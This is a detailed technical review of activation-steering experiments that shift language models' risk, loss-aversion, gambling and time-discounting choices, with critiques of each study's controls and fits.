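Tak and colleagues give two accounts of what fear vectors did to Qwen3-4B. In their main results, they describe a positive intercept, which they interpret as higher sensitivity to losses. In a later analysis of different doses, they report that λ rose from about 1 to 1.5 and attribute the intercept mostly to fear prompts. The two accounts are hard to tell apart at these stakes, because the frontiers in the table differ by at most $1.50 as long as both required gains stay below the $14 limit.

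Fear prompts at medium strength made the model refuse every flip. The fit then has no unique solution, because any frontier that lies above all the offers fits the refusals equally well. To draw one anyway, Tak and colleagues set λ slightly above the highest ratio of gain to loss that the model refused. That ratio was 2.8, for $14 against $5, which gives λ = 1.05 × 2.8 = 2.94. The actual λ could be far higher, or the model could have a large entry fee and no loss aversion. For losses, unlike gains, the prompt made the model more cautious than a typical human, because the median student's parameters imply accepting the flip of $14 against $5.

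### Unknown odds, prices and delays

People usually prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Tak and colleagues offered a choice between two urns, with a prize for drawing a red ball. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held an unknown mix. Without steering, Qwen3-4B mostly chose the known urn. Sadness prompts slightly increased this preference, but steering with sadness vectors reduced it, most strongly for large prizes. Sadness can also weaken ambiguity aversion in people.

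A chooser who doesn't care about ambiguity picks each urn about half the time, and so does one who answers at random. A vector that only added noise would therefore seem to reduce ambiguity aversion. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct looked neutral without steering, but Tak and colleagues noticed that it mostly followed the order of the options. In Qwen3-4B, the effect was stronger at higher stakes, which is some evidence against uniform noise, though noisier responses to large prizes would look the same.

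They also asked the models for prices of small items such as a mug. People usually demand more to sell an item they own than they would pay for it. Every unsteered model did the reverse. Qwen3-4B, for example, offered to sell for $5.17 on average and to buy for $7.89. In people, sadness raises buying prices and disgust lowers them. In Qwen3-4B, both vectors raised the average buying price, sadness to $9.95 and disgust to $10.14. Such similar results suggest that part of the effect had little to do with either emotion.

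With delayed rewards, the unsteered Qwen3-4B chose as if a longer wait required less compensation. The opposite pattern, with more money required for longer delays, was clearest in Qwen3-8B, with or without reasoning. Sadness makes people more impatient, but steering models toward sadness did not reliably produce sensible discounting in those that lacked it.

### Other models

Without reasoning, many models gambled at almost the same rate whatever the expected value, even when emotion steering shifted that rate in the human direction. For the coin flips, some of the fits implied that larger losses made a model more willing to accept the gamble. These estimates reflect a failure to use the amounts and should not be interpreted as loss preferences.

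Among the reasoning models, Qwen3-8B almost never gambled under fear prompts, so Tak and colleagues could not fit a stable utility curve. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, unlike in Qwen3-4B, fear prompts shifted the utility exponent more cleanly than fear vectors did. On its coin flips, fear prompts mainly raised the entry fee, while vectors changed the fee and the slope in different proportions.

The useful doses also vary widely between models. Tak and colleagues recommend 20 to 40 for Qwen3-4B, 80 to 100 for Qwen3-8B and 8 to 10 for Olmo. In their abstract, they describe vectors as psychologically more plausible than prompts but less reliable. The smooth decline of ρ with dose comes from one small model, and they found that vector effects did not replicate consistently across tasks and model sizes.

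### Is it the emotion or just the push?

Tak and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors, so their results alone can't show that the fear direction matters. Two other experiments with emotion vectors include this control, but their results conflict.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered 23 small models through games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They measured how far each choice moved as a fraction of the possible range. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing, emotion vectors moved its choices by 0.239 on average and random vectors by 0.245. The average movement in the direction expected from human studies was only 0.014 for emotion vectors and 0.003 for random ones.

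These figures call for some caution. Across all 23 models with written reasoning, the random vectors' average is 0.005 to 0.008 higher than the emotion vectors' average, which is oddly regular for separate measurements. The fear vectors may also have been poor. When Lin and colleagues steered single layers of Qwen2.5 models and asked the models how they felt, fear was the top answer at no more than 7 of 88 layers, even at doses far above those used in the games. Still, an emotion vector can change many decisions without making them resemble those of a person feeling that emotion.

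Steering had the opposite result on a task with a correct answer. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) built a fear vector from emotional photographs and added it to a 7-billion-parameter model that judges earthquake damage from pictures. The unsteered model labelled 27% of unsafe buildings as unsafe. The fear vector raised this to 76%, while a random vector and a happiness vector of the same length had no significant effect.

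Like Dong and colleagues, Zhou measured sensitivity (d′) separately from the criterion (c). Steering lowered c by 1.52 and d′ by 0.49, which implies that the steered model wrongly labelled about 10 of the other 28 buildings as unsafe, compared with none before steering. The direction of the vector clearly mattered, but steering mainly lowered the threshold for raising an alarm. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 65 test buildings. The fear vector in Qwen3-4B could likewise be specific to fear and still act mostly as a bias.

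### New preferences or disrupted ones

Tak and colleagues consider two views of how emotion affects human choice. In one, an emotion changes what people want, but they pursue their new preferences as coherently as before. In the other, emotion interferes with deliberation and makes choices inconsistent. They take the lower axiom scores as support for the second view, then treat the steered model as approximately rational to fit the curves.

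At moderate steering doses, Qwen3-4B still gambled more as the offers improved, and ρ changed smoothly. At high doses, expected value had less influence on its choices.

The model's written reasoning suggests how the disruption happens. Offered $105 tomorrow or $100 today, the unsteered Qwen3-8B compared interest rates at length and answered that it was indifferent. With a fear prompt, it argued that a frightened person would want the certain money now, and took the $100. With a fear vector at a dose of 100, the top of the recommended range, it wrote that it was shaking, lost track of the question and repeatedly wondered whether it had to name the worse option, then also answered $100. Both choices would count as impatience if only the answers were recorded, but under the vector the model may have been naming the option it liked less.

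Tak and colleagues also steered Qwen3-4B at a dose of 40 only while it reasoned, leaving the final answer unsteered, and the shifts in choice were broadly similar. The vector can therefore act through the reasoning alone, which then influences the unsteered answer much as an emotional prompt would. Lin and colleagues found that emotion vectors moved choices further with written reasoning than without it in 18 of 23 models. Reasoning makes the unsteered choices coherent enough to fit a curve and gives the vector more text to influence.

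Even at moderate steering strengths, nobody has shown that one new set of preferences explains all the steered choices. A lower ρ makes a model cautious about gains, but with λ = 1 it would still accept any coin flip that wins more than it loses. To explain the refused flips, the utility account therefore also needs a change in λ. A single bias against gambling would produce both effects, because the model would gamble less over gains and would refuse flips unless the possible win exceeded the possible loss by some margin.

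The existing gambles over gains could help decide between the two. With ρ = 0.8, the expected value of an even chance must be about 19% above the sure amount for a model to prefer it, which is $1.90 more than $10 and $19 more than $100. A constant bias with fixed sensitivity to dollars would require the same dollar premium in both cases. Tak and colleagues pooled the sure amounts when they fitted choices against the difference in expected value. Fitting each amount separately would show whether the required premium grows with the stakes.

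## Steering repeated bets on a slot machine

On a slot machine, a player decides how much to bet and whether to continue after losing. Steering can change both decisions, and so can earlier wins and losses. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) steered two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, as they played a slot machine. They found a direction that raises bets when added and lowers them when removed. But in another game, the same direction made Gemma choose risky options less often, so its effects are hard to explain as a change in Gemma's general attitude to risk.

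### Bankruptcy and the freedom to change a bet

The model starts with $100 and chooses each round whether to bet or quit. Each bet has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so a $10 bet either gains $20 or loses $10. On average the player loses 10 cents per dollar staked, so quitting immediately gives the highest expected balance.

Lee and colleagues ran four versions of the game on Llama, each with more freedom than the one before.

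| Version | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $70 bet | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model names one bet for the whole game, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model can change its bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Same, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

The model went bankrupt much more often when it could revise its bet, even though its average bet was smaller. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to betting again after losses, a form of loss chasing (trying to win back losses by playing on or raising the stake). Being able to bet less may have mattered as much as being able to bet more. After losing a fixed $70 bet, the model had to stake its remaining $30 to continue, and it usually quit. With adjustable bets, it could keep playing without staking everything, and it staked about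 $490 in total instead of $68.

In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game loses money on average and that quitting at once is best. With adjustable bets, Llama's bankruptcy rate fell from 82% to 47%, and Gemma's fell from 15% to zero. This information doesn't change the odds or the prizes, so it shouldn't affect a player who understands the game and simply likes risk. The models either hadn't worked out that the game was unfavorable or took the statement as a hint to stop.

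### A direction from large and small bets

To build the steering vector, Lee and colleagues started with the bet share, which is the stake divided by the current balance. The bet share depends partly on how the game has gone, since a $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 20% of $50. So they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the bet share from the balance and the round number. They then subtracted this prediction from the actual bet share. The remainder shows whether a bet was unusually large or small for that balance and round.

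They then took the quarter of rounds with the largest remainders and the quarter with the smallest. At each layer, the behaviour-built direction is the average activation in the first group minus the average in the second, scaled to length 1. They left out the 500 games they later used for testing and prompts that asked the model to set itself a profit goal.

This target is closer to risk-taking than the one Zhu and colleagues used, which mostly measured how good a gamble's odds were. But rounds with large bets may still differ from rounds with small bets in other ways. For example, subtracting the effects of balance and round number does not fully remove the effect of having just won or lost.

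Lee and colleagues add the vector at six consecutive layers, 16 to 21 of Gemma's 42 and 14 to 19 of Llama's 32. At each layer ℓ the edit is

h ← h + d · σ_ℓ · v_ℓ,

where d is the dose and σ_ℓ is 3% of the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. A dose of 3 therefore adds a push of 9% at each layer. The stream carries every push forward, so if the six vectors point in similar directions, together they can reach about half of its length. The edit applies to every token of the prompt and the reply. Unlike the late layers where Zhu and colleagues got their largest effect on choices, these layers leave the model plenty of room to combine the vector with the balance and the odds.

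To remove a direction, they subtract the part of the stream that lies along it:

h ← h − (h · v_ℓ) v_ℓ.

For comparison, they repeated the tests with a balance direction, which tracks the remaining money and the round number, and with a readout direction. To get the readout direction, they fitted a regression that predicts betting from the 200 most informative features of a sparse autoencoder, then used the autoencoder's decoder to turn the regression weights into a direction in the residual stream. They also added random vectors of the same size.

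### Adding and removing the direction

The table gives changes in the average bet share. The first column of results is the slope, the change for each unit of dose.

| Direction | Gemma, added (slope) | Gemma, removed | Llama, removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-built | +0.046 | −0.037 | −0.052 |
| Sparse-feature readout | +0.008 | −0.003 | −0.019 |
| Balance | +0.007 | +0.046 | −0.006 |

In Gemma, the slope for the behaviour-built direction corresponds to a rise in bet share of about 0.28 between doses of −3 and +3. For comparison, a prompt asking the model to set a goal raised its bet share from 0.051 to 0.216. The slope was 4.4 standard deviations above the average for 20 random directions. The slopes for the readout and balance directions were within the random range.

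Llama's bet share rose by 0.113 over the dose range. At the top dose, the effect was almost four standard deviations above the average for random directions, but Lee and colleagues used only five random directions at that dose. With so few, the standard deviation is uncertain, so the result corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.02.

The removal test compared 200 decisions with and without the edit, using the same game states and random seeds. Gemma's average bet share fell from 0.066 to 0.028, with 62 bets going down and 17 going up. Llama's fell from 0.211 to 0.159, with 46 going down and 24 going up. Removing only half of the component had as large an effect in Gemma and about half the effect in Llama.

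Removing a direction can act much like adding a negative dose of it, so removal and addition are not fully independent. Removal sets the component along v to zero instead of its usual value. If the usual value is far above zero, this gives the model a large push in the negative direction. Removing the balance direction raised Gemma's bets by more than removing the behaviour-built direction lowered them. Lee and colleagues conclude that the part of the activations that tracks the balance normally restrains betting.

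The average bet share also combines changes in how often the model quits with changes in how much it bets, because quitting counts as a bet of zero. In a sample of 50 decisions without a goal prompt, unsteered Gemma quit 64% of the time and had an average bet share of 0.051, so it staked about 14% of its balance when it bet. A vector that only stopped it from quitting would raise the average to about 0.14 without making any individual bet larger. Part of the effect could therefore be a constant bias toward playing, and separate figures for quitting and bet size would show how much.

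Strong doses also produced replies that the researchers could not read as bets. They kept a dose in the slot-machine analysis if at least 80% of Gemma's replies, or 50% of Llama's, were readable. The results for Llama at strong doses may therefore depend partly on which replies remained readable.

### Why the readout did not move bets

At layer 22, the sparse-feature regression explained about 17% of the variation in Gemma's adjusted bet share and 11% in Llama's, yet adding the readout direction hardly changed the bets. The choice of layer doesn't explain this, because Lee and colleagues could also predict betting from the layers they steered, and in Llama they had refitted the regression at each of those layers.

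Fitting the regression to the raw activations instead of the sparse features did produce a direction that steered betting. Gemma's bet share rose from 0.034 at a dose of −2 to 0.206 at +3, although this comparison had no random-direction control. The failure therefore came from the sparse-feature fit, not from using regression, possibly because a few hundred features leave out parts of the activations that influence the bet. Other signals that can be read from a model also fail to steer it.

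The first version of the paper, from September 2025, made the much stronger claim that specific sparse features directly control risk-taking. Lee and colleagues compared Llama's activations in 211 games that ended in bankruptcy with those in 6,189 games that the model quit. They found 3,365 features that differed, then set features to their average value in one group or the other while the model decided. They classed 441 features as causal, 361 of them "safe" and 80 "risky".

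The final version, for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, describes the readout evidence as correlational and attributes changes in bets only to the direction built from behaviour. The new tests do not strictly refute the old ones, because changing one feature is a different intervention from adding a weighted combination of 200. But with 30 trials per condition and more than a thousand features in the original tests, some features will seem to have large effects by chance, and averaging over those that passed exaggerates the typical effect. The first version's summary also misreported a 29.6% increase in stopping as a 29.6% reduction in bankruptcy, while its results showed a 14.2% reduction.

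Llama's behaviour also changed between versions. It went bankrupt in about 3% of all games in the first version, compared with 72% of games with adjustable bets and 0.4% of games with a fixed $10 bet in the final version. The features from the first version may therefore relate to a different pattern of play.

### The same direction in other games

If the vector changes a general attitude to risk, it should also make the model take more risks in other games. Lee and colleagues tested this in Gemma with an investment game with four options and a mystery wheel that the model can choose to spin. They built a direction for the target behaviour in each of the three games, including the slot machine, and a shared direction from all three. They then added each of the four directions to the model's activations in every game.

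They predicted the sign of all 12 effects in advance from the angles between the directions. Two of the combinations involved directions almost at right angles, so they excluded these from the main count. They required at least eight of the other ten to succeed, but only seven did. The table gives each effect in standard deviations from the average for random directions.

| Direction | Slot-machine bets | Risky investments | Wheel spins |
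|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-machine bets | +6.0 | −2.2 | +3.4 |
| Risky investments | −2.9 | +3.3 | +0.3 |
| Wheel spins | +4.2 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Shared | −3.7 | +3.5 | −0.3 |

All three failures were on the wheel, which the unsteered model already spun 82% of the time. Lee and colleagues point out that this left little room for an increase. But negative doses had plenty of room to reduce spinning, and even the direction derived from the wheel had almost no effect. Two of the seven successes came from directions tested in the game they were derived from, so only five are evidence of transfer. In Llama, the slot-machine direction worked in its own game, but the investment and wheel directions shifted behavior in their own games the wrong way.

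The negative signs matter more for the utility question than the missed pass mark. The direction that raised Gemma's slot-machine bets made it choose risky investments less often, and the direction for risky investments lowered its slot-machine bets. Lee and colleagues had predicted both effects, which count as successes because the test was about the geometry of the directions. But a higher utility exponent would make gambling more attractive in both games.

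Within the investment game, the direction for choosing risky options and the direction for betting a larger share had a cosine of −0.67, so they were largely opposed. This may help explain the result. The model may treat a risky option and a large stake as alternatives, the way a cautious investor puts less money into a riskier asset. Each figure in the table is based on only three random directions, so no single entry is reliable, but the shared direction shows the same reversal.

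### All or nothing

The game's odds also give a direct test of whether a moved utility curve could explain the bets. The calculation below uses those odds, not data from the paper. Suppose a player has the utility function u(x) = x^ρ for the final balance and stakes a fraction f of it. A win multiplies the balance by 1 + 2f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so expected utility, relative to quitting, is

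E(f) = 0.3 · (1 + 2f)^ρ + 0.7 · (1 − f)^ρ.

If ρ is 1 or less, the best stake is zero, because the player gets no extra utility from risk and each bet loses money on average. If ρ is above 1, E(f) is convex, so its highest value is at one of the two ends, f = 0 or f = 1. Quitting gives 1 and staking everything gives 0.3 · 3^ρ. The second is larger when

ρ > ln(10/3) / ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

At an exponent of 1.05, quitting scores 1, staking half scores 0.96 and staking everything scores 0.95. At 1.15, the scores are 1, 0.98 and 1.06. Staking half is not the best choice at any exponent. The current balance cancels out of the comparison, and having more rounds left doesn't change the exponent above which staking everything beats quitting.

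If a vector gradually raised ρ, an error-free player should therefore keep betting the same way until the exponent passed 1.10, and then stake everything. Gemma's average bet share instead rose with the dose. The average could rise smoothly if Gemma staked everything in a growing share of rounds, but there is little sign of this in its unsteered slot-machine play, where it averaged only 0.029 on an indicator for bets of at least half the balance. The small bets it usually makes also don't fit a power curve, even without steering.

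Noise in the model's choices could reconcile these results. When the best stake is zero, any mistake means placing a bet, so noisier choices lead to more betting. But for betting to rise across the whole range of doses, the vector would have to make choices noisier at positive doses and more precise at negative ones. A bias toward betting could also explain the rise.

Mistaken beliefs about the odds could also produce partial bets. In the final version of the experiment, the payout and the win rate are in two optional parts of the prompt, so the model does not always see them. A player who thinks the chance of winning is 40% expects to make money. This player's best stake is about 21% of the balance with ρ = 0.5, and about 10% with ρ close to zero. A change in either the curve or the believed odds could then change the stake gradually. Such beliefs can persist. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk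 Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 had to infer a slot machine's odds from its results, and its estimates settled within a few rounds and barely changed over 50 rounds.

A power utility curve cannot explain why a player would stake a larger share of the balance after losses, even if the player misjudges the odds, because it makes the best share the same at every balance. Prospect theory can explain this behavior if the player measures gains and losses from the starting $100. The table compares the best stakes for a player who considers one round at a time, and its last column uses Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter values.

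| Balance | Power curve, ρ below 1.10 | Power curve, ρ above 1.10 | ρ = 0.5, believes 40% chance | Prospect theory, measured from $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $100 | $21 | $0 |
| $80 | $0 | $80 | $16 | about $10 |
| $60 | $0 | $60 | $12 | about $20 |
| $40 | $0 | $40 | $8 | about $30 |

The prospect-theory player would never place the first bet. Once behind, though, the player bets just enough for a win to restore the original $100, so the share of the balance it bets rises from 13% at $80 to 75% at $40. Some of the models' explanations follow the same logic. In an investment game, GPT-4o-mini had $70 left, mentioned its previous loss and set a target of $100. A vector could strengthen this pattern by giving the starting balance more weight in the model's choices, without changing any exponent.

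The direct evidence that steering strengthens loss chasing is weak. In a separate run, Lee and colleagues found that the slope of Gemma's bet share against steering dose was 0.012 higher after a loss than after a win. But a player who bets $10 from a balance of $100 has $90 after losing and $120 after winning. If each unit of dose added the same number of dollars to the bet in both cases, the slope would be a third higher after the loss. At Gemma's average slope of 0.046, that alone would produce a gap of about 0.012. Comparing the vector's effect after wins and after losses at the same balance would separate loss chasing from the effect of balance.

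## Steering choices between sooner and later rewards

Steering can also change how much a delay matters to a model when it chooses between sooner and later rewards. Mráz and Shenk steered Qwen3-32B at a range of doses and measured how much money it required to wait. Averaged over delays from an hour to ten years, it required seven times as much at one end of the range as at the other. A hyperbolic discount rate combined with a constant preference for immediate money fits their results better than a hyperbolic rate alone. A change in a single exponential rate cannot produce the pattern they found.

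### Short-sighted answers in Llama models

Panickssery and colleagues built their "myopic reward" vector for Llama 2 from 950 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 50 others. A typical question offers $10 now or $100 after a week; *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses it as a worked example. Choosing the $10 implies a hyperbolic discount rate k of at least 1.29 per day, about 100 times the human rate measured with the Kirby questionnaire. Such questions can detect extreme impatience but provide almost no information about the shape of a discount curve.

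The vector also worked unevenly. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the short-sighted answer was 0.75 without steering. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.40, but adding it left the probability almost unchanged at 0.73. In free text, steering worked in both directions. GPT-4 rated the short-sightedness of the model's answers from 0 to 10, and the ratings averaged 0.20 with the vector subtracted, 1.65 without steering and 4.38 with the vector added. At a dose of 2, the model chose to have a cupcake now, and at −2 it chose to wait 30 minutes for a double portion.

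Results for a newer model are modest. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B on 50 open-ended prompts about myopic reward. Compared with no steering, a difference-of-means vector produced the target behaviour in six more answers, and a vector of probe weights in seven more. They then rebuilt both vectors after amplifying the sparse-autoencoder features that best separated the two kinds of text. Each rebuilt vector produced the behaviour in nine more answers than no steering, but a gain of two or three answers over the original vectors is small after a search over many settings.

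### Failures on individual questions

Contrastive vectors rarely have as uniform an effect as a higher discount rate, which would make immediate money more attractive in every question. Braun and colleagues tested these vectors in Llama 2 on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. On about a third of the questions, the vector lowered the log-odds of the answer it was meant to favor. This share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst.

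Braun attributes the failures to inconsistency among the examples. When the differences for single questions point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average that forms the vector. A single difference was typically about twice as long as the average in the sets where steering worked best, and more than four times as long in the sets where it worked worst. If the differences within a set have similar lengths, the typical angle between a single question's difference and the vector is about 60° in the best sets and more than 75° in the worst. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts changed the vectors' directions considerably but did not make steering more reliable.

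Researchers can partly predict these failures before they steer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* divides the squared length of the vector by the spread of the activations within the two groups of answers. It reports correlations of 0.69 to 0.82 between this ratio and the strength of steering in six newer models and 38 datasets. A clean separation between short-term and long-term answers is therefore a good sign that a vector will move choices, but it doesn't show whether the vector will change a discount rate or only favor one kind of answer.

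### Short-term and long-term plans in Qwen3-32B

Mráz and Shenk presented their experiment at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They built their vectors from 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer, and turned off Qwen3-32B's written reasoning. They steered one layer at a time, testing every fourth layer from 24 to 48 of the model's 64. Shenk also co-wrote the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, in which a similar vector shifted choices in the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

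The first test used new questions of the same kind, with the two answers in random order. On one set of 100 questions that mentioned time explicitly, the unsteered model chose the long-term answer 76.8% of the time. Steering at layer 44 with a dose of −128 lowered this to 33.7%, and a dose of +128 raised it to 93.1%.

These percentages leave out replies that the researchers' software could not read as a choice. When Mráz and Shenk repeated the test with random sampling, 12.2% of replies were unreadable at +128, compared with 6.6% without steering. The unreadable replies don't explain the increase in long-term choices. Even if all of them had been short-term at +128 and long-term without steering, the long-term share would still have been higher with steering (80%) than without it (76%).

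A second set of 300 questions had no explicit time words. In one, a system has failed, and the model must decide whether to contain the damage first or redesign the system to prevent a repeat. The gap between the best positive and best negative doses was 36.5 percentage points at layer 44, compared with 59.4 points for the questions with explicit time words. At the other six layers, it was between 5 and 15 points. Some of these questions have little to do with discounting, since even an engineer who cares only about the next decade would probably contain the damage first.

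### Putting a price on waiting

The money test comes closer to measuring a discount curve. In the prompt, a user describes an offer of one sum now or another after a delay, and asks which to choose. The model's reply is therefore advice to someone else, which may differ from what the model would choose for itself.

Mráz and Shenk used 12 delays from one hour to ten years. The later sum was 1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 or 100 times the immediate one, and the immediate sum ranged from $30 to $800. Each dose required 768 replies.

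To find the indifference multiplier m* for a delay, they combined the replies for all eight immediate sums and calculated

ln m* = Σ wᵢ qᵢ.

Here qᵢ is the share of replies that favor the immediate money at the ith ratio, and wᵢ is the width of the slice of the logarithmic scale around that ratio. If the model takes the immediate money at every ratio up to 5 and waits at 10 and 100, m* is about 7.1, because the slice around 5 ends halfway between 5 and 10 on the logarithmic scale.

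The table gives the results at layer 40. The geometric mean averages the 12 multipliers on a logarithmic scale.

| Dose | Geometric mean of the multipliers | Share of replies that chose the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| +128 | 1.12 | 80.4% |

Adding noise could not have produced both changes. Extra noise would raise the average from its unsteered value of 2.67 toward 10, the average for a random chooser, whether the dose was positive or negative. Positive doses of the vector instead lowered the average nearly to 1.

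Mráz and Shenk describe these results as large preference changes in both directions. But the same multiplier can result from choices that no stable preference would produce. They calculated it from a weighted average because, at some delays, the model sometimes waited for one sum but refused a larger one. For example, a model that took the immediate money only when the later sum was exactly ten times as large, and waited at every other ratio, would have a multiplier of 4.5, the same as someone who consistently required 4.5 times as much to wait.

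Dominated choices also barely affect the result. When the two sums are equal, a chooser who values money and dislikes delay should take the money now. But this ratio of 1 has only 0.1% of the total weight in the formula, while the ratios of 10 and 100 together have more than half. A vector that made the model recommend waiting ten years for the same $100 would hardly change the multiplier, so the share of replies that recommended waiting for an equal sum would be worth reporting separately.

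The prompt also always names the immediate sum first, so a vector that favored the option mentioned last would appear to increase patience. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the order was randomised in the questions about plans, but swapping the two sums would test it directly.

### Layers and random vectors

The money results did not depend on the choice of layer 40. The table shows the percentage-point gap between the best positive and best negative doses on the two sets of questions about plans. It also shows the average multiplier in a repeat of the money test with random sampling. Without steering, the multiplier in that repeat was 3.22.

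| Layer | Gap, explicit questions | Gap, implicit questions | Multiplier at −128 | Multiplier at +128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.9 | 4.6 | 8.48 | 1.63 |
| 28 | 25.3 | 10.2 | 10.95 | 1.46 |
| 32 | 37.6 | 11.0 | 15.20 | 1.10 |
| 36 | 37.5 | 14.6 | 12.08 | 1.12 |
| 40 | 28.0 | 10.0 | 7.84 | 1.18 |
| 44 | 59.4 | 36.5 | 10.08 | 2.36 |
| 48 | 25.7 | 14.6 | 15.11 | 2.09 |

At layers 32 and 48, negative doses raised the multiplier to about 15. Choosing at random would give 10, so the model must have favored immediate money. Layer 44 had by far the largest effect on the questions about plans, but its positive dose had the weakest effect on choices about money. If the vector changed one underlying time preference, the layers that work best for one test should usually work best for the other.

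As a control, Mráz and Shenk added a random vector at each layer, with the same length as the learned vector and at right angles to it. On the questions about plans, random vectors changed the share of long-term answers by at most 5.6 points. That is far less than the effect of the learned vector at layer 44, but about as large as the gap at layer 24 on the implicit questions.

For money, they divided the average multiplier at −128 by the average at +128. The learned vectors gave ratios between 4.55 and 14.46, depending on the layer. The random vectors gave ratios between 0.39 and 1.69, with no consistent direction. A ratio of 0.39 is a 2.6-fold shift in the opposite direction to the learned vectors. The learned direction clearly matters, but with one random vector per layer, it is hard to say how much of the effect at the weaker layers another random vector might have matched.

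Random vectors can have such effects because the vector added at a dose of 128 is so large. Its length is up to 63% of the residual stream's in the questions about plans and under 70% in the money test. At 63%, if the vector were at right angles to the stream, the next layer's rescaling would shrink the information already there by about 15%. Doses of 16 or less avoid most of this shrinkage, and a discount rate estimated at those doses would be easier to interpret.

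### One discount rate or a pull toward "now"

Mráz and Shenk did not fit discount curves to the steered choices. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, uses their summary values for a rough test.

At layer 40, the multiplier at −128 was a median of 4.90 times the multiplier at +128 across the 12 delays, and over 56 times at ten years. At ten years, the model steered to −128 recommended the immediate money in every readable reply, even when the choice was between $800 now and $80,000 later. Its multiplier was therefore recorded as 100, the highest ratio of later to immediate money tested, although the true value could be higher. No other delay, including five years, reached this cap.

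If the model at −128 follows an exponential curve, m(t) = e^(rt), a five-year multiplier below 100 means that r is less than 0.92 per year. At that rate, the multiplier would be 1.08 for 30 days and 1.25 for 90 days, the two middle delays of the 12. The median ratio could then be at most about 1.2, even if the model at +128 did not discount at all, but the reported median is four times as large.

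If the curve is hyperbolic, m(t) = 1 + kt, the same limit puts k below 0.054 per day. The multiplier could then be as high as 2.6 at 30 days and 5.9 at 90 days, and the median ratio as high as 4.3. The coarse grid of ratios could raise the measured median to 5.1, so the median alone does not rule out a hyperbola. But the reported geometric mean at −128 is 8.34, and a hyperbola within this limit could give at most 7.0, or 6.3 on the coarse grid.

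A constant pull toward "now" would scale the multiplier by the same factor at every delay. If that factor were 4.90, the ratio at ten years would also be 4.90, but it is over 56. The vector's effect grows with the delay, so a constant pull cannot fully explain it. The table compares these accounts with two combinations.

| Explanation | Median ratio | Measured ratio at ten years | Geometric mean at −128 |
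|---|---|---|---|
| Reported values | 4.90 | Over 56 | 8.34 |
| One exponential rate | At most 1.2 | Over 56 | At most 3.5 |
| One hyperbolic rate | At most 4.3 | Over 56 | At most 7.0 |
| Constant pull only | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Hyperbolic rate and a pull of 1.5 times | 4.7 | Over 56 | 8.3 |
| Exponential rate and a pull of 4.65 times | 4.9 | Over 56 | 8.3 |

Both combinations come close to the reported values, but each has two adjustable numbers and few values to match. They differ most at the shortest delays. To give up $100 now, the model at −128 would require about $150 in an hour under the first combination and $465 under the second. Mráz and Shenk write that most of the shift occurs at long delays, which fits the first combination better.

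An unusually shaped curve could also match the summary values without a pull. The multiplier would have to stay close to 1 for delays of up to a week, rise to about 5 over the next three months and then climb to more than 80 within a year. Random errors are a less likely explanation. They could raise the multipliers at short delays, but they should also have produced some recommendations to wait ten years, and there were none.

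Comparing immediate sums of different sizes is another way to test for a constant bias, which should raise the multiplier much more at $30 than at $800. Mráz and Shenk varied the sums over this range but combined them when they calculated the multipliers. If multipliers calculated separately for each sum didn't vary with its size, that would be evidence against a constant bias.

The choices at +128 are much easier to explain. A ratio just over 56 puts the ten-year multiplier at about 1.8, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 6% a year. At that rate, an exponential curve gives a geometric mean of 1.11 over the 12 delays, and a hyperbola with the same ten-year value gives 1.12, which matches the reported mean. The model at this dose could therefore have an ordinary, low discount rate, or it could be giving textbook financial advice by comparing each offer with what an investment might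 earn. The second would produce similar answers without any change in how much the model values the future.

### Abstraction, urgency and planning

Mráz and Shenk's vector may encode abstraction, urgency and strategic scope as well as time horizon, and these could also affect choices about money. Making the model's advice sound more urgent would favor taking the cash, while making it more strategic would favor waiting. The money test shows that the vector's effect extends beyond the kind of text used to build it, but not which of these components is responsible. One way to find out would be to repeat the test with a vector built from abstract and concrete answers that have the same time horizon.

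An experiment on travel planning also suggests that the vector does more than change a discount rate. Mráz and Shenk steered layer 40 while the model wrote itineraries for 180 requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark, then measured the share of commonsense checks that the itineraries passed. Moderate positive doses raised this share, and negative doses lowered it. The highest positive dose also lowered it, probably because the model's text became less coherent.

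Patience alone should not make an itinerary more sensible, but a vector that encouraged thorough, systematic answers could, and it might also make the model recommend waiting for a larger sum. The evidence is limited, however. Mráz and Shenk chose this measure because nearly all the unsteered plans were complete and very few met every requirement, which left little room for change on the stricter scores. The combined score also doesn't show which checks the vector affected, and they report no random-vector control for this experiment.

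All these results come from one model with its written reasoning turned off. Most of the models Tak and colleagues tested did not respond to delays in an orderly way, so a steering vector had no such response to change.

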